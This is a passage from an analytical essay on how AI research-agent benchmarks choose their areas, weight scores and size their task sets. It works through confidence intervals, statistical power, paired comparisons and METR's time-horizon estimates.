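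A benchmark's taxonomy can also be much broader than its tasks. Ai and colleagues classify the cases in SciVisAgentBench by scientific domain, data type, complexity and visualisation operation, and they acknowledge that the cases don't cover every part of this scheme. They kept the categories that came up consistently in workflows designed by experts. This makes the scheme realistic, but it leaves out any kind of work that none of the experts thought to submit.

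### Fields and stages

The grid below places six benchmarks by field (rows) and stage (columns), which makes gaps easy to see. This section describes two of them in detail: LifeSciBench, from OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), and a collection of requests from real research sessions, from *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026). An empty cell means only that none of the six has a substantial set of tasks for that field and stage.

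| Field | Question | Literature | Design | Execution | Analysis | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and AI | ARE-bench | ARE-bench | ARE-bench, FIRE-Bench | ARE-bench, FIRE-Bench, RE-Bench | ARE-bench, FIRE-Bench | ARE-bench |
| Life sciences | | LifeSciBench | LifeSciBench | | LifeSciBench, GeneBench-Pro, SciVisAgentBench | LifeSciBench |
| Physics, chemistry, astronomy | | | | | SciVisAgentBench | |
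| Social sciences | | | | | | |

These placements are approximate. For example, most of the projects that Lin and colleagues describe in detail are in computing, but one is a review article about a form of cell death. Even so, ARE-bench and LifeSciBench each fill most of one row, SciVisAgentBench fills part of one column, and GeneBench-Pro fills a single cell. If added, REE would run down the execution column.

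The reason is probably practical. A team that knows one field can write tasks about many stages of work in it, and a team with one good way of grading can apply it in many fields. Covering every stage in every field requires both kinds of breadth, which multiplies the work. With ten fields, seven stages and 20 tasks for each combination, a builder would need 1,400 tasks, nearly twice as many as LifeSciBench has.

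Lin and colleagues compared 24 benchmarks, including their own, and found that four cover every stage from surveying the literature to writing up the results. Several of the others, such as SWE-bench, were designed to test general software work, not research, so the share among research benchmarks is somewhat higher than one in six.

A benchmark that fills one row can still be excellent, as long as nobody uses it to make claims about the other rows.

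### Where the areas come from

OpenAI chose the areas of LifeSciBench by surveying working life scientists about the workflows they used most often in applied research. It grouped the answers into seven kinds of work: handling evidence, analysis, design and optimisation, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients), and communication. Then 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote 750 tasks. The benchmark also divides the tasks among seven biological domains, from genomics to clinical science, forming a grid of 49 cells with an average of about 15 tasks each.

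A survey about frequent work can miss work that is rare but important. A scientist may choose a new line of research only once every few years, but that choice can matter more than months of routine analysis. None of the seven areas is about choosing a research question, and in every example task that OpenAI has published, the scientist has already chosen one. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its technical paper reports how many scientists answered the survey or where they worked, so it is hard to judge whether other life scientists would have named the same seven areas.

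OpenAI also asked 453 experts who hadn't written any tasks to review them, and in 98.3% of their ratings the experts agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work. This is good evidence about the individual tasks but little evidence about coverage, because reviewers could find every task realistic without noticing that the set leaves out an important part of the work.

Liu, Ho and colleagues acknowledge in *LifeSciBench* that no single benchmark could include every type of problem in the life sciences. Their benchmark allows a model only one response per task, so it doesn't test revising an idea after seeing a result and trying something else. The tasks are also spread unevenly across seven kinds of work, with only nine for communication (about one per biological domain) and an average of more than 120 for each of the others.

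ARE-bench's areas come from records of what researchers ask AI agents to do. Lin and colleagues recruited researchers, collected their sessions with agents, and cut each session off at one request. The agent under test gets that request, a summary of the earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's files as they stood then, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. ARE-bench's taxonomy has seven stages, 33 broader requirements such as "experiment design", and 207 narrower ones such as "design stopping rules". The 75 tasks cover all 33 broader requirements but only 150 of the narrower ones.

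Each task has a checklist, with almost 16 items on average, and each item belongs to one stage. Most tasks involve several stages and are counted once for each, so the task counts below add up to 217. The last column shows the average score of seven models. A model passes a stage of a task only if it satisfies every checklist item for that stage.

| Stage | Tasks | Checklist items | Average score |
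|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 26 | 111 | 77.7% |
| Design | 41 | 268 | 59.5% |
| Data and environment | 20 | 45 | 86.4% |
| Code | 32 | 217 | 71.3% |
| Execution | 33 | 173 | 57.4% |
| Analysis | 34 | 92 | 71.2% |
| Writing | 31 | 267 | 61.9% |

Real sessions contain work that people might forget to mention in a survey, such as finding out which of four similarly named files is the current one. But the sessions only show what researchers already hand over to an agent. A researcher who doesn't trust an agent to judge whether an idea is new won't ask it to, so such judgments will be rare in the records however important they are. Lin and colleagues also selected requests whose outcome a grader could check, and they warn that their sessions may overrepresent particular projects, tools or groups of researchers.

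To build AARRI-Bench (June 2026) around the weaknesses of agents, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026, *Act As a Real Researcher*) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, to write tasks about difficulties they had met when using agents in AI research. Each of the 82 tasks has two labels. The first describes the challenge: "context" (knowing the field), "mindset" (independent judgement), "hands-on" (technical work) or "interaction" (working with tools and people). The second describes how much autonomy the agent needs, from adapting to an established workflow (32% of tasks) through integration (28%) and innovation (27%) to open-ended problems (13%).

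Contributors first chose the challenges freely. The organisers then checked how the tasks were distributed, asked contributors to work in particular directions, and finally assigned levels of autonomy and removed duplicates. Directing contributors after a free first round is a sensible way to fill gaps, although the tasks are still unevenly distributed. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks per challenge, but its percentages are consistent with 34 tasks for context, 21 for interaction, 14 for hands-on work and 13 for mindset.

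One task gives the agent a manuscript to review along with its data, which are fabricated. All the reported results end in the same digits. A human reader would probably notice, but of the 16 combinations of model and harness, only Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness did. The contributors looked for tasks that people find easy and agents get wrong, so the benchmark is useful for finding out what to fix but is a poor basis for estimating how much of a researcher's work an agent can do.

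Tasks can also be less demanding than their labels suggest. AARRI-Bench assigns about 11 tasks to its highest level, which is for problems that require deep insight and new methods. Yet almost all runs on the benchmark finish within ten minutes, and a script grades them. The highest-level tasks may be the most open-ended in the set, but a high score on them would be weak evidence that an agent can carry out an open-ended research project.

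A builder could combine the three methods, since each misses different things. Comparing scientists' survey answers with the session records can reveal work that either source leaves out. The builder can then add tasks based on known agent failures, but should report those results separately so that they don't distort the estimate of typical performance.

### How much should each area count?

An overall score is a weighted average. If *sᵢ* is a system's score in area *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight of that area, then

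overall score = *w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + … + *wₙsₙ*,

where the weights add up to 1. If a builder simply reports the percentage of tasks solved, each area's weight is its share of the tasks. Nobody has to choose these weights deliberately, and they can make a large difference.

About 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are mathematics, and seven other broad categories share the rest. Suppose system A scores 70% in mathematics and 30% in everything else. Its overall score is

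0.41 × 70 + 0.59 × 30 ≈ 46%.

If the eight categories counted equally, it would be

(70 + 7 × 30) / 8 = 35%.

Suppose that system B scores 40% in every category. It gets 40% under either method, so A is ahead by six points with the exam's own weights and behind by five with equal weights. A wins whenever mathematics makes up more than a quarter of the exam. Other broad exams have very different mixes. *The WoW* (2026), a paper about a collection of training text, sorts MMLU's questions by discipline and puts mathematics at 7.6%. With that weight, A would score 33%, seven points behind B.

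Equal weights depend on where the builder draws the boundaries between subjects. Splitting biology into genetics, ecology and physiology triples its weight without adding any questions. If all the subjects that contributors declared for Humanity's Last Exam were weighted equally, classical ballet would count as much as neuroscience. Equal weights also magnify the effect of chance in areas with few questions. In LifeSciBench, solving one more of the nine communication tasks raises the overall success rate by 0.13 percentage points. If the seven kinds of work counted equally, it would raise the score by 1.6 points.

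Changing the mix of tasks also affects comparisons over time. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passes 36.1% of LifeSciBench's tasks overall and 71.1% of those on communication. If OpenAI added 91 communication tasks to bring that area up to 100, and GPT-Rosalind did equally well on them, its overall pass rate would rise to 39.9%. The benchmark would arguably be better balanced, but a reader comparing the two pass rates would see progress even though the model hadn't changed.

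Some weights are harder to spot because they depend on how many tasks test a skill. Under ARE-bench's main score, a model succeeds on a task only if it satisfies every checklist item. A model that always failed at design could succeed on at most 34 of the 75 tasks (45%), because the other 41 have design items. One that always failed at preparing data and software could succeed on up to 55 (73%). Design therefore counts for more in the score, whether or not it matters more in research.

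No set of weights is neutral. Weighting activities by the time researchers spend on them suits a claim about saving labour, but a claim about new discoveries might call for much more weight on choosing questions. Builders can at least publish the score and number of tasks for each area, so readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

### The case for a few areas

Broad coverage is expensive, and much of it may be unnecessary. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI relies on this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. If a single general ability accounts for most of the differences between models, a benchmark builder can measure it by testing a few well-chosen areas and spend the rest of the budget on better tasks.

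Psychologists developed the statistical method for this question, factor analysis, to study human intelligence. With one factor, the model for the score of system *i* on test *j* is

*sᵢⱼ* = *aⱼ* + *bⱼgᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*.

Here *gᵢ* is system *i*'s general ability, *bⱼ* is how strongly test *j* depends on it, *aⱼ* is the average score on the test, and *eᵢⱼ* is everything else, including chance. The more of the shared variation *g* accounts for, the less a builder gains by adding areas to the benchmark.

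*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the method to the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, such as keeping track of shuffled objects or recognising sarcasm. The rank correlation between two puzzles averaged 0.64, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles share and was the most important factor for 15 of the 19.

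Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Larger models are better at almost everything, so any set of tests given to models of very different sizes will seem to share a common cause. His statistical model includes size and assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor then disappears, and three large factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning that needs some grasp of meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

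This weakens the case for a single factor, but the evidence only partly supports the explanation based on size. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change seems to come from the curve rather than from accounting for size. Separately, he removed the part of each score that size predicts, and the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something other than the number of parameters must make some models better across benchmarks, perhaps the quality of their training.

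The number of factors therefore depends a good deal on the statistical assumptions. Puzzles with fixed answers also resemble one another much more than the stages of research do. The correlation between choosing a research question and debugging a program might be much lower than 0.64, but we can't tell from these data.

### Correlation and mastery

Even a strong general factor would show only that models which are better in one area tend to be better in another, not that any of them is good at both.

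Five models might score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on data analysis, and 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% on experimental design. The correlation is perfect, so a builder who tested only analysis would also rank the models correctly on design. But even the best model fails three-quarters of the design tasks. In the formula, *aⱼ*, the average score on each test, shows how low the design scores are. Correlations don't depend on these averages, so factor analysis can't show that every model does badly on one of the tests.

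ARE-bench has a milder version of this pattern. Across its seven models, the published scores for the survey and execution stages have a correlation of about 0.95, though this is partly because some tasks involve both stages, and seven models is a small sample. The average score is 78% for survey and 57% for execution. Someone who saw only the survey scores could tell fairly well which model is best at running experiments, but would greatly overestimate how well it runs them.

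A builder could correct for this by testing some models in both areas and working out how one score predicts the other. But that still requires writing tasks for the second area, and the prediction may fail for a model trained differently. For example, intensive training on programming, where success is easy to check, could raise a model's coding score without much improving its judgement about which experiment to run.

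The general factor is also less useful for choosing between models of similar ability. Kearns's sample includes very weak and very strong models, and the large differences between them dominate the correlations. Models with similar overall scores differ mostly in their particular strengths. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max complete 39.6% and 37.8% of the tasks on ARE-bench, but they score 76.5% and 60.8% on its analysis stage, a difference of about five tasks out of 34.

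Kimi-K3 is another uneven model. Lin and colleagues point out that it ranks third of seven on code and last on writing. It holds third place by less than one task, but its score drops by 27 points from code to writing, compared with nine for the average model. A benchmark that tested only code would have made Kimi-K3 look like one of the stronger research assistants.

Evidence from LifeSciBench is weaker. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly identical average scores, 0.519 and 0.515 out of 1, but Gemini alone had the best result on 214 of the 750 tasks. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of complementary strengths. However, five equally good models would each come first on some tasks by chance, so the count alone doesn't show much. Stronger evidence is that Gemini's wins were more common on certain difficult tasks, such as those that require an exact DNA sequence or chemical structure,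 although the paper gives no figures for this.

The breadth a benchmark needs thus depends on its purpose. A few areas may be enough to track the general progress of AI systems, as long as new models resemble the old ones. They are not enough to support a claim that a system can do research, because a project can fail at any stage. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model on ARE-bench, averages 83% across the seven stages. If a project needed one success at each stage and failures were independent, it would succeed only 27% of the time, the product of the seven scores. The true figure could well be higher, since failures tend to occur together on hard projects and a human colleague can catch some of them. But an average lets a strong area offset a weak one, even though excellent code can't make up for an experiment that doesn't test the hypothesis.

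A builder who can't fill the whole grid could put a few tasks in each neglected area and look for areas where models do much worse than their overall scores suggest. New tasks would add the most information there.

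## How many tasks does each area need?

A few tasks in a neglected area can reveal a severe weakness. A system that normally solves 60% of tasks will fail five in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so if it fails all five tasks in one area, it is probably worse there. But if a benchmark has 23 such areas, there is a 21% chance that the system will fail all five tasks in at least one of them by chance alone. If the system solves three of the five tasks in an area, its true success rate there could be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

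### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving a task picked at random from an area. Give it 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. Its average score is *p*, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of solved tasks out of *n* has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The pass rate is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

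SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Halving the standard error of a benchmark score requires four times as many tasks. For a system that solves 60% of tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.4 points with 400.

The formula assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen set (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). The standard error describes how much the score would vary from one draw to another. Someone who only wants to know how a system does on these particular tasks can ignore it, but a claim about the system's ability in genetics or experimental design is a claim about the larger set. The real uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives, because benchmark builders rarely draw tasks at random and instead use papers they know and problems they can grade.

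### Why small samples need a different interval

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval is unsuitable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a system solves all five tasks in an area, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no doubt. If it solves three of the five, the interval runs from 17% to 103%.

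Both problems have the same cause. The formula requires the true rate *p*, but nobody knows it, so people use the observed rate instead. In a small sample the two can differ greatly, which makes the estimated error wrong too. With five tasks and a true rate of 60%, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true rates and found that even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

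The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids inserting the observed rate. It collects every true rate *p* that would make the observed rate *p̂* unsurprising, meaning every *p* for which *p̂* is within 1.96 of the standard errors that *p* itself implies. Solving that condition for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is roughly the pass rate the system would have with two extra successes and two extra failures. This shifts extreme results towards 50%, though the shift shrinks as *n* grows. In the simulations, intervals from both the Wilson method and a simple Bayesian method contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

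For a system that solves 60% of the tasks it gets:

| Tasks | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17–103% | 23–88% |
| 20 | 39–81% | 39–78% |
| 100 | 50–70% | 50–69% |
| 400 | 55–65% | 55–65% |

With 100 or more tasks, the choice of confidence interval formula makes little difference. With five tasks, the Wilson interval reflects the uncertainty but can't reduce it.

### Telling two systems apart

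Readers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and that takes more tasks than a single score does, because both scores contain chance error. Suppose system A solves 50% of tasks and system B solves 60%, and each gets its own set of *n* tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/*n*) = √(0.49/*n*).

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a test to detect a true gap in 80% of repetitions (a power of 80%), the gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a 10-point gap, solving 0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.49/*n*) gives about 385 tasks per system. A 20-point gap, 50% against 70%, would need 91 tasks, and a five-point gap about 1,560.

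With 100 tasks each, B's lead would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time. With five tasks each, B, the better system, would score higher only half the time. A would score higher 26% of the time, and the two would tie 24% of the time.

Small subsets of real benchmarks misrank models too. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how often a small selection of questions puts two models in the same order as the full set, using published results from several hundred language models on four large question sets. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no selection method correctly ordered models two points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including random selection, did so over 90% of the time. Models of the same size are harder to rank because they are often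 close in ability. Among models with eight billion parameters, 25 questions were too few to reliably preserve the order of 51% of the pairs.

One selection method could reliably separate models more than four points apart with just ten questions, but those questions were chosen using up to 300 other models' answers to the full set. No such records exist for ten newly written research tasks. Yauney and colleagues also count a ranking as consistent if it is right 80% of the time, which is a lower standard than statistical significance.

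### Giving both systems the same tasks

The figure of 385 assumes that the two systems get separate tasks. In practice they usually get the same ones, and some tasks are hard for everybody. If B happens to get an easy set, so does A, and that part of the chance error cancels out. Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two systems' scores. When the scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

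For pass-or-fail tasks, only the tasks that exactly one system solves affect the gap. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only B solves and *c* the share that only A solves. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its variance over *n* tasks is (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*. If the two systems succeed and fail independently, *b* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.20, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed.

Real systems solve many of the same tasks, though. *AutoformBench* (2026) has 341 tasks in which models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Nine models all solved the same 129 tasks and all failed another 59, which leaves 153 that could affect their ranking. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks the other solved. If B solves 95% of the tasks A solves, then *c* is only 0.025 and *b* is 0.125, and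 about 110 tasks are enough to detect the ten-point gap.

A paired test can therefore show a difference between two systems even when their intervals overlap. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, with an interval from 48.9% to 58.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6%. An interval of similar width around DeepSeek's score would overlap Astra's by more than three points, but a paired test found the difference significant (p < 0.01). GPT-6 Sol scored 51.4%, which was not significantly different from either. A leaderboard would rank Sol second, although the benchmark does not establish where it ranks relative to the other two.

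### How much does 86 to 81 show?

REE gave each system one run per problem, so each result is a single pass or fail. Xuan reports 86 wins for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81 for GPT-6.1 Sol, with Wilson intervals of 78–91% and 72–87%, which overlap heavily. A paired test might still find a difference between the two systems, but the published totals don't show which problems one system won and the other lost.

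The totals do limit how strong the evidence from such a test could be. In the case most favourable to Claude Opus 5.5, it won on all 81 problems that GPT-6.1 Sol won, and the results differ only on its five extra wins. If the systems were equally good, each of those five problems would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all five favouring the same system would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, so p = 0.0625. This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and any other split consistent with the totals would be weaker evidence. For example, if Claude alone won on ten problems and GPT alone won on five, p would be about 0.30.

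So the win counts can't establish which of the two is better, but they can separate systems that are further apart. For example, GLM-5.3 won on 67 problems. Even if those included all 14 that Claude Opus 5.5 did not win, p for the difference between the two models would be below 0.01.

The results for individual domains are much weaker, since each domain has only about four problems. The interval for a system that wins all four is 51% to 100%, and for one that wins three it is 30% to 95%. A comparison of two systems' win counts needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, even if all of them favour the same system. Four give p = 0.125, so no comparison within a domain of four problems can be significant.

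### Many areas at once

Testing more areas also raises the chance of a false positive. If two equally good systems are compared in 23 areas, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 69% chance that at least one area will show a significant difference. A builder can guard against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. But with 23 areas the threshold falls to about 0.002, and detecting a difference between scores of 50% and 60% then takes about 750 separate tasks per system in each area, nearly twice as many as without the correction.

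Rankings of many models have the same problem, since nine models make 36 pairs. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models, each tested on 14,042 questions. He used Holm's method, a less severe correction. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant, though each would have passed the usual threshold if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so an analysis that paired the models' answers question by question might confirm some of these gaps.

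Instead of treating each area separately, a statistician can fit a model that shares information between them. A simple version estimates the rate in an area as a weighted average of the area's own pass rate and the overall rate. The weight on the area's own rate is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*),

where τ² is the variance of true rates between areas, σ² is the variance of a single task's result, and *n* is the number of tasks in the area. Suppose a system's overall rate is 50%, its true rates typically differ from this by ten points, and it solves four of five tasks in one area. The weight is 1/6, so the estimate is 55% rather than 80%. If it solved 80 of 100 tasks, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 74%.

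On average, this gives better estimates than the raw pass rates, as long as the areas are similar enough that results in one help predict results in another. But a system that failed all five tasks would get an estimate of 42%, which would hide the severe weakness that a few tasks in a neglected area are meant to find. A builder who uses such a model should also publish the raw counts.

### Related tasks count for less

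The standard error also assumes that tasks are independent. Ten questions about the same dataset are not, because a system that misreads the dataset may get all ten wrong. If tasks come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance increases by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0 the grouping does no harm. With ρ = 1 the factor is *m*, and each group is worth one task.

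Miller measured this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for their grouping by passage. A standard error about three times as large means about nine times the variance, so the 9,622 questions give the same precision as roughly 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

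In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents try to improve on the methods of published papers. Its 39 sub-tasks come from only five papers, an average of almost eight per paper. The sub-tasks would be worth about 13 independent tasks if ρ were 0.3, and about nine if it were 0.5. Even the error adjusted for grouping is hard to trust with so few groups, since Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals corrected for grouping were also unreliable in small samples.

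Checklist items are grouped by task. Lin and colleagues use 1,173 items in ARE-bench, but these belong to only 75 tasks. If items within a task correlate at ρ = 0.3, all 1,173 would carry about as much information as 220 independent items. Wang and colleagues avoid one source of this problem in FIRE-Bench by taking a single task from each core paper.

### Partial credit

Graded scores can reduce the number of tasks needed, because results with a given average vary most when every task is scored pass or fail. At an average of 50%, pass-or-fail results have a variance of 0.25, while scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.083, so a third as many tasks give the same standard error. Miller points out that a report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the pass-or-fail formula to fractional scores, which made some of its confidence intervals wider than necessary.

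The saving is smaller if partial credit also narrows the gap between systems. Suppose systems A and B both get most of the way through nearly every task, but B finishes more of them. Their pass rates might differ by ten points and their graded scores by only four, a gap 2.5 times smaller. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of that factor, so the builder would need more tasks than with pass/fail scoring, despite the lower variance. Partial credit helps most when it rewards the steps on which systems differ.

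### How many tasks current benchmarks have

Benchmarks that give agents whole projects are mostly small. RE-Bench has seven tasks, as does Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench*, a set of machine-learning research competitions that tests whether agents can invent new methods. *AIRS-Bench* (2026) has 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers. FIRE-Bench has only 40 fully tested tasks, although Wang and colleagues say that their release of 100 papers makes it one of the largest benchmarks of end-to-end research.

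Larger collections usually cover more areas, so the number of tasks per area stays low. The table includes *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests long engineering projects, and DeepResearch Bench (described in *ResearchRubrics*, 2025), which requires long reports on doctoral-level problems. SDE (covered in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*) consists of questions about scenarios taken from real research projects.

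| Benchmark | Tasks | Areas | Average per area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve postdoc-level science problems | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| OWE-Bench | 26 | 4 | 6.5 |
| REE | 100 | 23 | 4 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | 22 | 5 |
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 | 21 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | about 300 | 23 | 13 |
| SDE | 1,125 | 43 | 26 |

The averages make some of these benchmarks look better than they are. Bowyer and colleagues note that some FrontierMath categories have fewer than three problems. For GeneBench-Pro, the average uses the narrow subdomains that Li and Ho list as areas, and the ten broader domains have about 13 problems each.

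OWE-Bench shows how much one task can matter. In physical engineering, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 54.4 points and Claude Opus 5.5 averages 40.8, although Claude Opus 5.5 ranks higher overall. This gap may not reflect a particular strength in physical engineering, because the domain has only five tasks. A 68-point difference on one task would produce the whole gap even if the two systems tied on the other four. *OWE-Bench* averages eight trials per task, which reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky attempts but not the effect of which five tasks the builders chose.

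Cost is the main reason task counts are so low. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and experienced lawyers labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. An expert can take much longer to prepare a research project than to label a contract.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's time-horizon estimates are a prominent case of conclusions resting on a few tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

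1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half. To locate that point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results set a lower limit on *h* but hardly any upper limit.

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 only from 289 to 320 minutes, but lowered the top of the interval from 21 hours to 12. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for models since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, so AI progress appeared faster even though the models were the same. METR attributes most of the changes to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. It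 had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The added tasks were soon too few. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20.

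Earlier estimates had a similar weakness at shorter task lengths. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. Its 59-minute horizon may therefore reflect its skill at cybersecurity as much as its ability to do long tasks, and the two can't be separated with so few tasks.

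The fitted curve partly compensates for gaps like this because it uses results at every length to estimate success at each one. When a commenter on the essay recalculated the horizons using only tasks of nearby length, the intervals became somewhat wider, but the overall trend was similar. This suggests that the long-run growth in time horizons, which appears across many models and a wide range of task lengths, is much better established than the horizon of any single model. A recent model's exact horizon depends on a handful of long tasks.

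### Are a few realistic projects better than many short tasks?

Someone who builds long projects might object that statistical precision is of little use if the tasks don't resemble research. A 12-hour project tests planning, recovery from mistakes and the interpretation of ambiguous results, which no number of five-minute questions can test.

A few realistic projects can be better evidence than many short tasks, depending on the question. Suppose 400 short tasks give a score with a standard error of 2.4 points, but the score overstates success on real projects by 20 points. Twenty realistic projects have a standard error of about 11 points and no such bias. The 20 projects are then better evidence of how often the system would succeed on a real project, as long as the short tasks are off by more than about 11 points. The short tasks may be better for comparing two systems, because a bias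 that affects both equally cancels out.

A single project can also show that something is possible. If an agent proves one of Erdős's open conjectures and mathematicians confirm the proof, a benchmark doesn't need 400 tasks to establish that AI systems can sometimes do this. Estimating how often they can do it takes more attempts. The Princeton-based test of open-ended research had no successes in two attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 66%. A test this small is most useful for what experts learn about how the agents failed.

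The reply is weaker where it claims that long projects make up for their small number by producing more data. A builder could grade hundreds of decisions in a 12-hour run, but they all belong to one group, so the design effect applies. As *m* grows, the number of independent tasks a group is equivalent to approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, a thousand graded decisions from one project are equivalent to about 3.3 independent tasks. A firm estimate of how often agents succeed therefore requires more projects.

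Adding tasks is expensive, especially if people have to attempt them too. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At $50 an hour, one attempt at each of 385 eight-hour tasks would cost $154,000. That is a lot for an academic group, but small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

A sensible compromise is to use many short tasks to compare systems and a smaller set of realistic projects to check whether the short tasks overstate ability. A few projects are enough if the short tasks overstate it by a lot. For example, if a system scores 90% on short tasks but completes two of 20 projects, the confidence interval for its project success rate is about 3–30%, well below 90%.

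### What 5, 20, 100 and 400 tasks can show

The table gives the smallest lead that an area's tasks can detect with 80% power when the weaker system has a 50% success rate. The calculation assumes independent pass-or-fail tasks, a single comparison, and a separate set of tasks for each system.

| Tasks in the area | Detectable lead | Claims the area can support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | The system can do this kind of work at least sometimes, or it is much worse here than elsewhere |
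| 20 | 38 points | The system usually succeeds, or usually fails |
| 100 | 19 points | Its success rate is within about ten points of its score, and it is clearly better than a much weaker system |
| 400 | 10 points | Its success rate is within about five points of its score, and it is better than a fairly close competitor |

Five tasks can't reliably distinguish a system that always succeeds from one that succeeds half the time. With 20 tasks, a system has to solve at least 15 to show that its true success rate is above one half. If two systems attempt the same tasks and their results overlap as much as those on *AutoformBench*, 100 tasks are enough to detect a lead of about 11 percentage points, and 400 are enough to detect a lead of about four. More tasks are needed if the tasks are related or if systems are compared across many areas.

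REE would need 9,200 problems to have 400 in each of its 23 domains. It would be more realistic to report results only for its five broad areas, which average 20 problems each. If a system beats the expert solutions on at least 15 of 20 problems in an area, that is enough to show that it usually beats them there, but 20 problems are too few to rank Claude Opus 5.5 against GPT-6.1 Sol.

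## Can the answers and the grading be trusted?

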